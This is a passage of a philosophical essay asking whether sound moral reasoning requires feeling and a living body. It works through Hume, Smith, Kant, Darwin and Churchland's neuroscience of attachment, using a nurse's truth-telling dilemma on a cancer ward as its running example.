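# Does sound moral reasoning depend on emotion and on human biology?

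## What does it mean to say that moral reasoning needs feeling?

Philosophers have long asked whether people tell right from wrong by feeling or by reason. The modern debate dates from the eighteenth century, when David Hume traced moral approval to sentiment and Immanuel Kant held that reason alone gives the moral law. Sentimentalism is the family of views on which feelings explain, make up, justify or ground moral judgements. Moral rationalism is the view that reason alone can show what is right, so moral knowledge does not require feeling. The debate has revived in recent decades, largely because psychologists and neuroscientists have taken it up, as Eggers (2022) notes in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*. Some thinkers go further and hold that the feelings involved belong to living, social, dependent animals and could not exist apart from them. Much of the disagreement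 depends on which of several different relations between feeling and reasoning the word "needs" stands for.

### A hard truth on a hospital ward

A nurse on a cancer ward is changing a drip when the patient asks her whether he will be home by spring. His scans make it almost certain that he will not. The doctor has told his daughter but not him, and the daughter has begged the staff to say nothing. He asks lightly, but he is gripping the bed rail and does not look at the nurse. She has a few seconds to decide what to say.

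Nurses often face such moments. Cheng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *The physician-nurse collaboration in truth disclosure*, surveyed nurses at an oncology conference in the Chinese province of Hunan, 279 of whom had told patients truths of this kind. When asked what made it difficult, 75.6% chose fear of the patient's distress or of a suicide attempt, 71.7% the family's wish to hide the truth, and 36.2% fear of burdening themselves. In Italy, Testoni, Wieser and colleagues (2020), in *Lack of Truth-Telling in Palliative Care and Its Effects among Nurses*, interviewed 25 nurses and 22 nursing students. Some described changing the subject, staying out of the room or avoiding the patient's eyes, because they could neither lie nor tell the truth. These self-reports show that feeling is present in such decisions, but they don't show that good decisions need it.

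*Affect* is the general word for any state that feels good or bad, or that moves a creature toward or away from something. The nurse's flat mood from a bad night counts as affect. An *emotion* is affect directed at an object, as in her dread of this conversation or her irritation with the daughter.

Affect might enter her decision when she first notices that he is frightened. Perhaps her own chest tightens, and if she feels fear because he does, that is *empathy*, which Hume and Adam Smith called "sympathy". Or perhaps she feels no fear and recognizes his from his grip on the rail. Nursing researchers call this stage moral sensitivity, which *Moral Sensitivity, Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*, following the psychologist James Rest, describes as awareness of how one's actions can affect others. In *Moral Sensitivity and Emotional Intelligence in Intensive Care Unit Nurses*, nurses with more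 emotional intelligence (skill in reading and managing emotions) also had higher moral sensitivity. This correlation doesn't show whether a nurse could have moral sensitivity without emotional intelligence.

Then she has to weigh what she has noticed: his fear, the daughter's plea, and his chance to arrange the time he has left. *Empathic concern* may give his fear its weight. This means caring about how another person fares, whether or not one shares the feeling. Prinz (2011), in *Against Empathy*, distinguishes concern from empathy using the example of a drug addict taking another hit. An onlooker who shares the addict's euphoria is empathising, while one who worries about him is concerned. Similarly, a patient on the ward may be cheerful because nobody has told him anything, and a nurse who only empathised with him would be cheerful too.

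Suppose she concludes that she ought to tell him. That conclusion is a *moral judgement*, a verdict that something is right, wrong, good or bad. *Moral reasoning* is the process by which she reaches the verdict, tests it and would revise it if, for instance, he said he would rather not know. People reason soundly when they notice what matters, weigh it well and respond to good objections. Giving the accepted answer is not enough, because a nurse could say the right words by reciting the hospital's policy on honesty and never notice that he is really asking who will look after his wife.

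Once she has judged that she ought to tell him, she still has to do it. She can sit down on the edge of the bed and tell him, or she can check the drip and leave.

### Six claims in one word

Somebody who says that moral reasoning needs feeling could have any of the following in mind.

| Claim | What it asserts | In the nurse's case |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental | No one learns morality without feeling | Had she never felt guilt, pity or shame, she would not understand what is wrong with deceiving him |
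| Operational | Competent adults use feeling when they judge | Her feelings help to produce tonight's verdict |
| Constitutive | A moral judgement is partly a feeling | Thinking the lie wrong partly consists in being averse to it |
| Epistemic | Knowing or justifying what is right takes feeling | Without feeling she might hit on the right answer but could not know it |
| Motivational | Without feeling the verdict moves no one | She would conclude that she ought to tell him, and walk away |
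| Metaphysical | What is right depends on how creatures like humans respond | The lie is wrong because of how people do, or would, respond to it |

One person who had lacked the relevant feeling since infancy but still came to understand moral rules would refute the developmental claim. The claim's plausibility therefore depends heavily on which feeling is meant. Prinz argues that children could learn morality without empathy. A child whose parents punish her for hitting a playmate feels fear, sadness or shame, senses that their love is at risk, and copies their outrage, and she may not think about the playmate at all. Passos-Ferreira disputes this account of moral development in *In defense of empathy*, and *From ape empathy to human morality?* reconsiders the idea that empathy is a necessary stage on the way to morality. But even if Prinz is right about empathy, almost everything he puts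 in its place is another kind of feeling, so his argument doesn't refute the broader claim that moral development needs feeling of some kind.

Evidence that verdicts stay the same when feelings change or are absent would count against the operational claim. The speed of a verdict proves little. If the nurse knows at once that she must tell him, she may have relied on feeling or reasoned without being aware of it. People do simple sums unconsciously, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* points out, and those sums are still rational. The same entry distinguishes how people produce moral judgements from whether the procedure is reliable. The nurse's verdict might well depend on feeling and be unreliable for that reason, if she decides out of dread of a scene.

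The constitutive claim is harder to test. A critic needs someone who sincerely judges the lie wrong but has no aversion to it, and a defender can always reply that such a person is not really making the judgement, only saying the words. So the argument tends to move from findings to concepts. Prinz (2006), in *The emotional basis of moral judgments*, concluded from work in psychology and neuroscience that emotions are in some sense both necessary and sufficient for moral judgements, and argued that to judge something wrong is to have a sentiment of disapproval toward it. Jones (2006), in *Metaethics and emotions research*, replied that anyone competent with moral concepts would withdraw a verdict on learning that disgust induced by hypnosis fully explained it. A genuine moral judgement must be responsive to reasons, and a mere feeling of disgust is not. Eggers objects to the inference itself: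 emotions could be necessary for moral judgements, and able to alter them, without being what the judgements consist of. Similarly, bread needs heat to bake, and more heat changes the loaf, but the loaf does not consist of heat. This objection seems right, so evidence that emotions influence moral judgements, however strong, will not by itself establish the constitutive claim.

A person who knew what was right by some means other than feeling would be a counterexample to the epistemic claim. Prinz imagines a speaker who learns that his remark hurt someone only because she tells him so. He feels none of her hurt but still has reason to reproach himself. This again counts against the need for empathy but not against the need for affect in general, since the reproach may itself be a feeling. A more general objection is that feelings cannot justify anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's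 *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) presents the philosopher Michael Brady's version. If someone says that she sees a dog, nobody asks her why, but if she says that she is afraid of the dog, the question makes sense, and "because I am afraid" is no evidence that the dog is dangerous. Showing only that feelings often mislead would not refute the epistemic claim, just as a person's poor eyesight does not prove that she can find out the colours of things in some other way.

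A person who felt nothing and yet regularly did what she judged right would count against the motivational claim. But affect, as defined above, includes any state that moves a creature toward or away from something, so whatever moved this person would count as affect, and the claim is close to trivial. It becomes interesting only if "feeling" means something narrower, such as an emotion or a state that someone consciously feels. The nurse who judges that she ought to speak, feels nothing and walks out fits the motivational claim very well, but she is an apparent counterexample to the constitutive claim.

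The metaphysical claim is about moral facts, not the people who reason about them. In its simplest version, whether an act is wrong depends on how people actually respond to it. Slavery is the usual counterexample. If everyone came to approve of it, we would naturally say that people had become worse, not that slavery had become right. Defenders usually reply that what matters is how an informed and impartial observer would respond.

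Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the next. The philosopher Shaun Nichols, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, holds that people treat the rule against harming others as a moral rule rather than a convention because they independently recoil from suffering, but that they can sometimes apply the rule without feeling anything. If the nurse is at the end of her third night shift and too tired to feel much, she can still judge that the lie would be wrong, using a rule she holds because of years of feeling. Something close to the developmental claim is then true of her, but the operational claim is false of this verdict.

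Philosophers usually cut the field into four. Kauppinen (2012), in *Sentimentalism*, gives a compact version:

- Explanatory sentimentalism: emotions fundamentally explain moral judgements.
- Judgement sentimentalism: moral judgements consist of emotions, or of attitudes or beliefs about them.
- Epistemic sentimentalism: emotions are basic sources of moral knowledge or justification.
- Metaphysical sentimentalism: moral facts are facts about what causes or merits emotional responses, or else mere projections of sentiment.

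The developmental and operational claims both fall under the explanatory kind, since Kauppinen allows that emotion might be necessary for each judgement or only for having the capacity to judge. Judgement sentimentalism is broader than the constitutive claim because it includes the view that the nurse's verdict is a belief about how an impartial onlooker would feel, which she could hold without feeling anything herself. The motivational claim has no kind of its own and serves mostly as a premise in arguments for the others. These four views are independent of one another too. Sabine Roeser, for example, is an epistemic sentimentalist but not a metaphysical one, because she thinks that moral emotions are judgements which directly grasp moral facts, and that those facts do not depend on anyone's feelings.

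### From feeling to a living body

The step from feeling to biology needs a second premise. Reduced to its bones, the argument runs:

1. Sound moral reasoning needs affect.
2. Affect needs a living body or an evolved way of life.
3. So sound moral reasoning needs a living body or an evolved way of life.

A *way of life* here means the pattern of needs, dependence, growth and relationships characteristic of a kind of creature. Philosophers also call this a "form of life". The conclusion follows if the words keep the same meaning from line to line, but most of the problems with the argument concern whether they do.

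If "needs" in the first premise expresses only the developmental claim, the most that follows is that a sound reasoner must have had a living body while she was learning. Even less follows about the reasoner from the metaphysical claim. Some creatures' responses would have to settle what is right, but she would not have to be one of those creatures, just as a colour-blind person can learn from others which things are red. On the motivational claim, she needs a body to act on the verdict but perhaps not to reach it. The operational claim does make affect part of the reasoning, but it only describes how competent adults judge and leaves open whether someone could judge soundly without affect. The argument reaches its full conclusion only on the constitutive claim, that affect is indispensable to the judgement itself, or the epistemic claim, that affect is indispensable to knowing that the judgement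 is right.

The word "sound" also matters. Eggers asks whether people with severe emotional impairments have stopped making moral judgements or merely make different and perhaps inappropriate ones. If they merely judge worse, that gives some support to the first premise but none to the constitutive claim. He also cautions, however, that any reasonable rationalist would expect someone with badly damaged emotions to misapply rules about harm, because applying them requires understanding what hurts people. Such a person's problem may be a lack of the information that feeling normally supplies.

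The second premise combines two premises, one about having a living body and one about having an evolved way of life, and a creature might in principle meet one condition without the other. Whether either is necessary for affect depends on what an emotion is, and theories of emotion differ on that.

People who defend the view that moral reasoning needs feeling and a body often limit it to moral reasoning *as humans understand it*. This makes the claim safer but much weaker. It may mean that feeling is part of the human concept of moral reasoning. In that case, if a being noticed a patient's fear, weighed it sensibly and answered every good objection, all without feeling, we would have to call what it did something else, but that wouldn't show that it did it badly. The qualifier may instead mean only that the claim is about how humans reason morally, in which case it implies nothing about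 other ways of doing so.

Evidence about people cannot by itself show that all sound moral reasoning requires feeling. Eggers observes that in empirical work, "necessary" can reasonably mean that a psychological regularity has no known exceptions, though it is always conceivable that the same result could come about differently. Even if every sound moral reasoner ever studied relied on feeling, all of them were human, with the same kind of brain and much the same kind of childhood, and a different kind of reasoner might not need it. Cows cannot live on grass without a rumen, the large first chamber of the stomach, but horses can, because they have an enlarged hindgut. A biologist who had studied only cows might wrongly conclude that every animal that lives on grass needs a rumen. The example does not show that moral reasoning can be done without feeling, and perhaps it cannot. To show that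 it cannot, a defender of the first premise has to pick out some part of the task, such as giving the patient's fear its proper weight against his interest in knowing, and explain why only affect could do it.

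## Why did Hume and Smith base morals on feeling, and why did Kant refuse?

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued against philosophers such as Samuel Clarke, who held that right and wrong lie in eternal relations between things. On their view, these relations are the same for every rational being and bind even God, and people discover what is right much as they discover truths of geometry. Hume answered that someone could know every fact about an act, and every relation between those facts, and still have no view on whether it was wrong. He thought that forming that view also requires a feeling.

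### Knowing and being moved

One of his arguments is about motives:

1. Moral judgements influence what people feel and do.
2. Reason alone never influences what people feel or do.
3. So moral judgements do not come from reason alone.

Hume takes his first premise, that morals influence how people act, from common experience. People hold back from some acts because they think them unjust and make themselves do others because they think them obligatory. He adds that nobody would bother to teach morals if they had no effect on behavior.

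The second premise needed more argument. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, an earlier section of the *Treatise*, Hume divides reasoning into two kinds: comparing ideas, as in arithmetic, and learning from experience what causes what. A merchant adds up what he owes because he wants to pay his debts, but the sum alone doesn't make him want to pay. And we don't care that one thing causes another if we are indifferent to both. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he adds that every chain of reasons for acting comes to an end. A man exercises to keep his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. The nurse on the cancer ward can work out that if the patient hears the truth tonight, he will have time to arrange care for his wife. If she cared nothing for either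 of them, knowing this would not move her to tell him.

People sometimes seem to act calmly against their feelings. Hume replies that they are following calm passions, such as benevolence or a general desire for good, which disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for reason. He may well be right, but if people can have a passion without noticing it, nobody can confirm the second premise by looking inward. Its support has to come from the claim about what reasoning can and cannot do.

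Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't obviously follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* points out that, for the argument to work, the first premise has to mean that a moral judgement moves people by itself, without any further passion, and that Hume gives no support for this. Suppose an engineer calculates that a bridge will not bear a lorry. She reached her finding by reasoning, yet it keeps drivers off the bridge because they want to stay alive. A rationalist can likewise say that people work out by reasoning that a lie would be wrong, and those who want to act rightly don't tell it. Hume's argument therefore supports the motivational claim, if every desire counts as a feeling, but gives little support to the epistemic claim that knowing what is right requires feeling.

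### The oak and the murdered parent

Hume's other argument addresses the epistemic claim directly. He asks the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side. Hume argues that the reader will find motives, passions, choices and thoughts, but no further fact that is the vice. The reader finds the vice only by looking inward and noticing a feeling of disapproval.

Hume argues against a rationalist who says that vice is a relation and not a separate fact. He thinks pure reasoning can establish four relations: resemblance, contrariety, degrees of a quality, and proportions of quantity and number. All four hold between inanimate things as well as between people. He imagines an oak that drops a seed, which grows into a sapling that outgrows and finally destroys its parent. The oak caused the sapling to exist and the sapling caused the oak to die. The same relations hold between a parent and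 the child who murders him, yet nobody thinks the sapling wicked. If the relations are the same and only the murder strikes us as wrong, we cannot have learned that it is wrong by discovering the relations.

Hume anticipated the objection that, unlike the oak, a child who murders a parent chooses to kill and knows what he is doing. He says the child's will is only the cause of the killing, as the laws of matter are in the oak's case, and different causes can produce the same relations. He addresses knowledge with another example, incest, which people condemn in humans but not in animals. Someone might explain that animals are innocent because they lack the reason to see that incest is wrong. Hume answers that incest must then already be wrong before anyone sees it, so the animals' acts would be just as vicious, even though the animals could not tell.

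Neither answer is much of a problem for a careful rationalist. A son who intends his mother's death has a relation to that death that a sapling cannot have to anything, and Hume gives no good reason for ignoring it. His point about incest only defeats the view that an act becomes wrong because the agent knows that it is wrong. A rationalist can appeal instead to knowledge of ordinary facts, such as that this woman is his mother and that the blow will kill her. Hume himself relies on such knowledge in the *Enquiry*. He says Oedipus made an innocent mistake because he did not know that the man he killed was his father, whereas Nero knew everything that mattered when he killed his mother Agrippina. Yet shortly afterwards Hume writes that a young tree which destroys its parent stands "in all the same relations with Nero", even though his treatment of Oedipus implies that Nero's knowledge is a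 relevant difference between them.

This reply answers only part of Hume's argument. Even after we include the murderer's will and knowledge among the facts, he can still ask how reason gets from the facts to the verdict. His example is ingratitude. Returning ill will for good will involves a relation he calls contrariety, but so does returning good will for ill will, which we admire. A rationalist might answer that we discover by reasoning that an argument is invalid, even though none of its sentences is the invalidity. That seems a fair answer as far as it goes, but logicians can state the relation between premises and conclusion that makes an argument valid, and Hume is asking for the moral equivalent. He says that if the rationalists have some new relation in mind, he cannot reply until somebody points it out. He puts the burden of proof on them but does not prove that they cannot meet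 it.

Even if Hume's argument from the facts of a murder works, what it establishes is also open to dispute. Hume compares vice and virtue to colours, sounds and heat, which scientists of his day took to be perceptions in the mind. Some interpreters listed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy take him to mean that a moral judgement just is a feeling or expresses one, which is the constitutive claim. Others think he means that it states the fact that a trait would cause disapproval in a suitably placed observer, which is closer to the metaphysical claim. The argument doesn't show which reading is right. It doesn't even establish that wrongness depends on human responses, because we would also find no wrongness in the facts if nothing were really wrong.

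### Sympathy and how to correct it

Hume still had to explain why anyone should feel disapproval when the victim is a stranger. His explanation is sympathy (empathy, in today's terms), and *Of the love of fame* describes how it works. In his psychology, an idea is a copy of an impression, such as a sensation or a passion, and differs from it only in being less lively. The nurse sees the patient's hand on the bed rail and forms an idea of his fear. She also always has a very lively awareness of herself. Because all human beings are alike in body and mind, and he is right beside her, some of that liveliness passes to her idea of his fear. If enough passes, the idea turns into fear.

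Sympathy can also arise when we see the causes of a feeling. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume imagines attending one of the more terrible surgical operations, which in his day were done without anaesthetic. Watching the assistants lay out bandages and heat the irons would fill him with pity and terror before the operation began. Hume thinks moral approval also comes from sympathy. We approve of generosity because we share the pleasure of the people who benefit from it.

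Sympathy is biased because it depends on likeness and closeness. Hume says that we sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers, and more with our countrymen than with foreigners. Yet we give the same approval to the same qualities in China as in England. If sympathy varies while approval stays the same, approval would seem to come from something other than sympathy.

Hume answers that we correct for our position. Each of us stands in a different place, and that place keeps changing, so if we all spoke from our present feelings, we would constantly contradict one another and ourselves. To be able to talk at all, we settle on a "common point of view". We set aside our own interest and consider how a person's character affects the people who deal with him. A master may feel more love for his diligent servant than for Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history, but he doesn't conclude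 that the servant is the better man. He knows that Brutus would move him more if he were equally near. In the same way, we don't call a face less beautiful because we see it from twenty paces.

Hume admits that we often can't correct our feelings, and says that we then correct at least our language. In such cases, the verdict on Brutus rests on knowing what one would feel rather than on feeling it. A Humean can therefore accept that the nurse who is too tired to feel anything has still made a moral judgement. Hume's theory makes feeling fundamental to moral judgement as a whole but doesn't require a fresh feeling for every verdict.

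Hume's theory also has a gap in explaining why we should sympathise with everyone who has dealings with a person, and not only with those we already like. He can't say that we feel for all of them, because the common point of view is there to correct what we feel. His reason is that their interests are the only ones that look the same to every observer. That explains how people come to agree, but not why their agreement is fairer than that of a town that has decided to ignore the foreigners living there.

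### Smith's impartial spectator

Adam Smith, Hume's friend, also based morals on sympathy but explained it differently. In *Of the Propriety of Action*, the first part of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he argues that we do not directly experience what other people feel and can form an idea of it only by imagining ourselves in their situation. The resulting feeling need not match theirs. We pity a man who has lost his reason even if he is laughing and singing, and we feel for the dead even though they apparently feel nothing.

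Smith's account helps with the patient who is cheerful only because nobody has told him the truth. A nurse who imagines herself in his place as Smith describes, knowing what his scans show and that he has a wife at home, will be afraid for him rather than share his good mood. Hume can partly explain her fear, since he lets sympathy start from the causes of a feeling, but his observer is still meant to pick up the feeling the other person has. Smith's observer responds to the other person's situation, including things that person doesn't know.

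In Smith's account, I judge your anger by imagining being wronged as you were. If I would be about as angry as you are, I approve of your anger as proper. If I would be much less angry, I think you are overdoing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that I decide whether an act deserves reward or punishment by sympathising with the gratitude or resentment of the people it affected and with the motives of the person who did it. Because my imagination may be biased, the test is whether an *impartial spectator*, an informed onlooker with no stake in the matter, would go along with the feeling. Conscience is the same test applied to myself, and I try to calm my passions until such an onlooker could share them.

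Smith tests the idea in *Of the foundation of our judgments concerning our own sentiments and conduct*, the third part of the book. He imagines an earthquake swallowing up the whole empire of China. A humane man in Europe would express his sorrow, reflect on how precarious life is, and go back to his business or pleasure. Yet the same man would not sleep tonight if he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow. Smith then asks whether the man would let a hundred million people die to save the finger, and answers that the world has never produced a villain who could consider it. The AdamSmithWorks *TMS Reading Guide* connects the comparison to the question of whether people who naturally see themselves as more important than others can learn to treat them well.

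The man's passive feelings are nearly all about his finger, so they cannot be what stops him. Smith rules out "the soft power of humanity" and the "feeble spark of benevolence", and credits "reason, principle, conscience" instead. Hume had written that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not offend against reason, and Smith appears to contradict him here.

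Smith doesn't go as far as that. In the same passage he explains that self-love gives way to "a stronger love, a more powerful affection", the love of what is honourable and noble. Later in the book he allows that we use reason to form general rules about conduct, but insists that our first perceptions of right and wrong come from immediate feeling. The earthquake example is therefore strong evidence against the view that people matter in moral reasoning only as much as we feel for them, but not against the claim about motivation, since Smith names the affection that moves the man.

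Smith's theory of sympathy gives the sentimentalist more support on the epistemic claim. If people learn what others feel only by imagining what they would feel in the same situation, someone with no feelings could not do so. But this argument assumes that imagination is the only way to learn about others' feelings, and people also learn what hurts others when others tell them.

### Kant's law for every rational being

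Immanuel Kant knew Smith's book and was drawn to the impartial spectator, but he would not let morality rest on anything peculiar to human beings. The core of his case comes early in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) and goes roughly like this:

1. A moral law binds with strict necessity, whatever a person happens to want. The command not to lie holds for every rational being and not just for humans.
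2. Human feelings depend on how human beings happen to be made. They vary between people, and other rational beings might not have them.
3. So the moral law cannot rest on human feelings. It must rest on reason, which all rational beings share.

Hume and Kant both accept that a morality based on feeling depends on the nature of the creatures who feel. Hume writes that the standard of truth lies in the nature of things, while the standard of taste, which for him includes moral taste, arises from "the internal frame and constitution of animals". (Darwin later tried to explain how animals came by that constitution.) Hume was content with this dependence, but Kant thought it meant that a system based on feeling would not be morality.

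Kant's argument depends on its first step, that morality gives every rational being a reason to act, whatever that being feels. If visitors from another planet deceived the patient to see what he would do, most people would call it wrong without asking what the visitors were made of. A sentimentalist can agree, although this judgement seems to favour Kant. A standard that comes from human responses can apply to the conduct of beings who don't share them, just as surveyors can measure mountains in Peru with the metre, a French invention. But the sentimentalist cannot easily say that the visitors have any reason to care. Kant needs that stronger claim, and someone who doubts it will not be persuaded by an argument that starts from it. His argument shows that if the first step is true, the metaphysical claim of the sentimentalists is false.

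Kant did, however, offer the relation that Hume had asked to see. People act on maxims, which are policies of the form "in this situation I will do that", and Kant's test is whether a person could will their maxim as a law for everyone. Suppose the nurse's maxim is to tell a comforting lie whenever the truth would hurt. If all nurses did so, patients would learn to disregard comforting answers, and the lies would stop comforting anyone. Her lie can work only if most other nurses are honest, so she cannot both rely on it and will that every nurse follow her maxim. On this account, an act is wrong because of how its maxim relates to the same maxim as a universal law. A sapling has no maxims, so the oak is not a counterexample.

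This answers Hume, but incompletely, because the test gives different results for different descriptions of the same act. A policy of lying only to dying patients whose daughters have begged for silence might pass if such cases were rare enough. We have to decide which features of the situation belong in the maxim, and a sentimentalist will say that we do so by feeling.

### The man who has lost his sympathy

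Kant's most famous example against feeling, also in the *Groundwork*, is of people so sympathetic by temperament that they delight in making others happy. He says that their conduct deserves praise and encouragement but has no true moral worth, because it agrees with duty only by luck. On the ward, for example, the nurse may tell the patient the truth out of sympathy for him, or deceive him out of sympathy for the daughter.

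Kant then supposes that such a friend of humanity loses all sympathy for others because of his own grief. He can still help people in distress, but their distress no longer moves him. He forces himself to help anyway, simply because it is his duty. Kant says that his action then has genuine moral worth for the first time.

If we find Kant's example believable, as most of us probably do, it shows that people can act well without sympathy. But Hume describes almost the same man elsewhere in the *Treatise*. He says that someone who finds he lacks a good motive that other people have may hate himself for it, and do the right thing from a sense of duty. For Hume this self-hatred is a passion, so the man's behavior is consistent with his claim that reason alone never moves us. Kant's description doesn't settle whether his account of the man or Hume's is correct. The example is also not evidence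 against the developmental claim, since the man had a great deal of sympathy before his grief. Kant adds a second man who is cold by nature, but he too is imaginary, and Kant doesn't say how he learned what his duties were.

### Why Kant thought we need moral feeling

Kant did give feeling a place in morality. *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) defines moral feeling as a susceptibility to pleasure or displeasure merely from being aware that an action agrees or conflicts with duty. Kant says that no human being lacks it entirely, and that someone who did would be morally dead. He argues that we have a duty to cultivate moral feeling but cannot have a duty to acquire it, because a person without it could not be put under any obligation.

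Kant also asks people to cultivate sympathy. They should not try to escape painful feelings by avoiding sickrooms, debtors' prisons or places where they will find the poor. He thinks nature gave us these feelings to accomplish what the thought of duty alone might not. The Italian nurses who stayed out of the patient's room were avoiding what Kant says people ought to seek out. But he didn't value shared pain for its own sake. If a friend is suffering and I can do nothing for him, catching his misery only means that two people suffer, and Kant denies that there could be a duty to increase the evils in the world.

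Kant is still not a sentimentalist. He refuses to call moral feeling a moral *sense*, because a sense gives knowledge of an object and this feeling gives none. In his view, people find out by reason what the law requires, and the feeling follows. The *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) likewise treats respect for the law as a feeling that reason produces. So Kant rejects the epistemic and metaphysical claims, but for human beings he accepts something very close to the motivational one.

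Kant and Hume still disagree about whether the feeling that moves us can come from reasoning alone. Kant conceded at the end of the *Groundwork* that nobody can explain how pure reason could produce such a feeling. Hume would have taken this as an admission of defeat, but he was not entitled to rule out the effect in advance. He held that we learn what causes what only from experience, so only experience could show whether concluding that a lie would be wrong can, by itself, make a person unwilling to tell it.

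## How could moral feeling have grown out of the lives of social animals?

In *The Descent of Man*, Charles Darwin sought the origin of the feelings on which Hume had based morals in natural history. He thought it highly probable that any animal with strong social instincts, including affection between parents and young, would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as powerful as a human's. On this view, an animal that already cares about its companions needs only a good memory and the ability to reflect before it can feel remorse.

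### Darwin's swallow and his bees

Darwin says that social animals enjoy one another's company, feel some sympathy for one another and help one another, though only within their own group. These feelings are nearly always present. Hunger, fear and the wish for revenge are often stronger at the time, but they pass and are then hard to recall vividly. If such an animal became intelligent enough to keep remembering its past actions, and it had taken food from a hungry companion, it would compare a faint memory of its own hunger with a concern for the companion that was as strong as ever. It would then feel dissatisfied or even miserable. Once the animals could talk, the group could also tell each member how to behave, and each would listen because it cared what the others thought.

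Darwin illustrates this with swallows, which often desert their late nestlings in autumn when the urge to migrate overcomes them. Once a mother had reached the south and the urge had passed, she would feel an agony of remorse if she could not stop picturing her young dying of cold and hunger. In Darwin's view, she has the affection that remorse requires but lacks the mental activity to keep picturing them.

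This explains why an animal might regret what it did, but people can also feel regret when they have done nothing wrong. Darwin retells a magistrate's story about an Aboriginal man in Western Australia who believed that his wife's death obliged him to kill a woman from a distant tribe. The magistrate threatened him with prison. The man stayed for some months, grew very thin and said that he could not rest or eat. Then he disappeared for more than a year and came back in good health, and his other wife said that he had killed a woman. Darwin counts the man's misery as remorse, but its persistence hardly shows that he ought to have killed her. Darwin seems to accept this, saying that "ought" merely implies awareness of a rule of conduct, however the rule arose, and that we even say a pointer dog ought to point.

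Darwin also thought that what a conscience requires could depend on how a species lives. If people grew up under exactly the conditions of hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. He thought the bees would still have a conscience, because they would feel conflicting impulses and be miserable after following the wrong one.

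The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would look for a milder way to control the population. Darwin answered that humans had often solved the same problem by killing baby girls, so there was no reason to expect mildness from clever bees. But people in most of the world have since come to condemn infanticide, partly by arguing about it, which gives Sidgwick's prediction some support. The writer Frances Power Cobbe feared that virtue would not survive if people accepted Darwin's theory. He replied in part that bees had acquired their instincts for the good of the community. That may explain why the bees kill, but it justifies the killing only if the good of the community is what matters, and natural history can't tell us whether it is. (Whether evolved feelings are a reliable guide to right and wrong, and whether each species has its own natural standards, are separate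 questions.)

### From warm blood to conscience

Darwin said he did not know how parents had come to love their young, although he thought natural selection was largely responsible. Patricia Churchland, a philosopher who has spent much of her career among neuroscientists, has tried to fill in the steps. In *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, Churchland (2024) recalls attending a 2007 talk by Larry Young, who compared prairie voles, which stay with their mates, with montane voles, which do not. He traced the difference to where in the brain each species has receptors for the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin.

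Churchland (2010), in the lecture *Morality and the Mammalian Brain*, begins with self-maintenance. Every animal has neural circuits that make it look for food when it is hungry and warmth when it is cold, and she says these circuits embody values in the most elemental sense. Warm-blooded animals, which appeared about 200 million years ago, could forage at night, when their cold-blooded competitors slowed down, but gram for gram they needed about ten times as much food. This favoured animals that could learn a lot quickly. Learning that much requires a brain that can grow after birth, so the young were born immature and helpless. A turtle can lay her eggs in the sand and leave, but an early mammal's young would have died without care. Evolution therefore modified the circuits for looking after oneself so that they also covered one's young, or as Churchland puts it, "me" became "me-and-mine".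 Relatively small genetic changes could then have extended this care to mates, kin and friends.

Attachment makes this care last. Mother and young feel pain when separated and pleasure when reunited. Oxytocin is central to Churchland's explanation of attachment. In her address *2016 AAAS Induction*, Churchland (2020) cites the finding that a virgin ewe injected with oxytocin in the brain will nudge a lamb to suckle and huddle over it. The evidence from voles once looked just as strong. Infusing oxytocin into the brains of female prairie voles made them prefer a partner to a stranger, and a drug that blocks oxytocin prevented this preference, according to the review *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*.

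Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) then tested the idea genetically, in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*. They used gene editing to breed three lines of prairie voles with no working oxytocin receptor, housed each animal with a normal mate for seven days, and let it choose between that mate and a stranger. Males and females from all three lines spent more time huddling with their mates, much as normal voles do. Parents without the receptor cared for their pups, although mothers without it had fewer pups survive to weaning, and those pups weighed less. The voles had lacked the receptor since conception, so other chemical pathways may have compensated for its absence. The drugs used in earlier studies may also have acted on something besides the receptor. A follow-up, *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*,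 found that lacking the receptor does change how voles behave when they first meet a potential mate, and that the change differs between females and males.

Churchland's account can accommodate this result, since she always said that oxytocin works alongside other chemicals, but she can no longer treat it as indispensable to attachment. Experiments that blocked oxytocin in adult voles may have shown only that bonding normally uses it, not that bonding requires it.

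Churchland thinks pain also matters after infancy, because it gives a group power over its members. Edge's *Why Rejection Hurts* presents the hypothesis that the attachment system came to use the signal for physical pain, so that being cut off from others would hurt as an injury does. Brain scans at first seemed to support this, because rejection and physical pain activate some of the same regions. In 2014, however, Choong-Wan Woo and colleagues found that the patterns of activity within those regions differ, so the brain may not be using the same signal for both. Churchland's argument only requires that exclusion hurts, which few people doubt. Because approval feels good and disapproval feels bad, young animals learn their group's habits by imitation and by trial and error. A human child develops what we call a conscience as it absorbs its group's norms in this way and learns to solve social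 problems.

The parts of this story about care explain why a nurse might mind that her patient is frightened. The part about norms explains less, because a child who learns through approval and disapproval can learn a cruel rule as easily as a kind one. Churchland accepts this, and told her 2016 audience that neurobiology explains "the platform, and only the platform" for morality, and that settling particular rules takes negotiation, good sense and practical wisdom. In *The Nature of Moral Motivation*, Churchland (2019) adds that neuroscientists understand very little about reasoning, and that she doesn't know what it is. So her account supports the developmental claim that people come to morality through feeling, but it can't show how much of their later reasoning depends on feeling.

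### Do other animals care, and do they mind unfairness?

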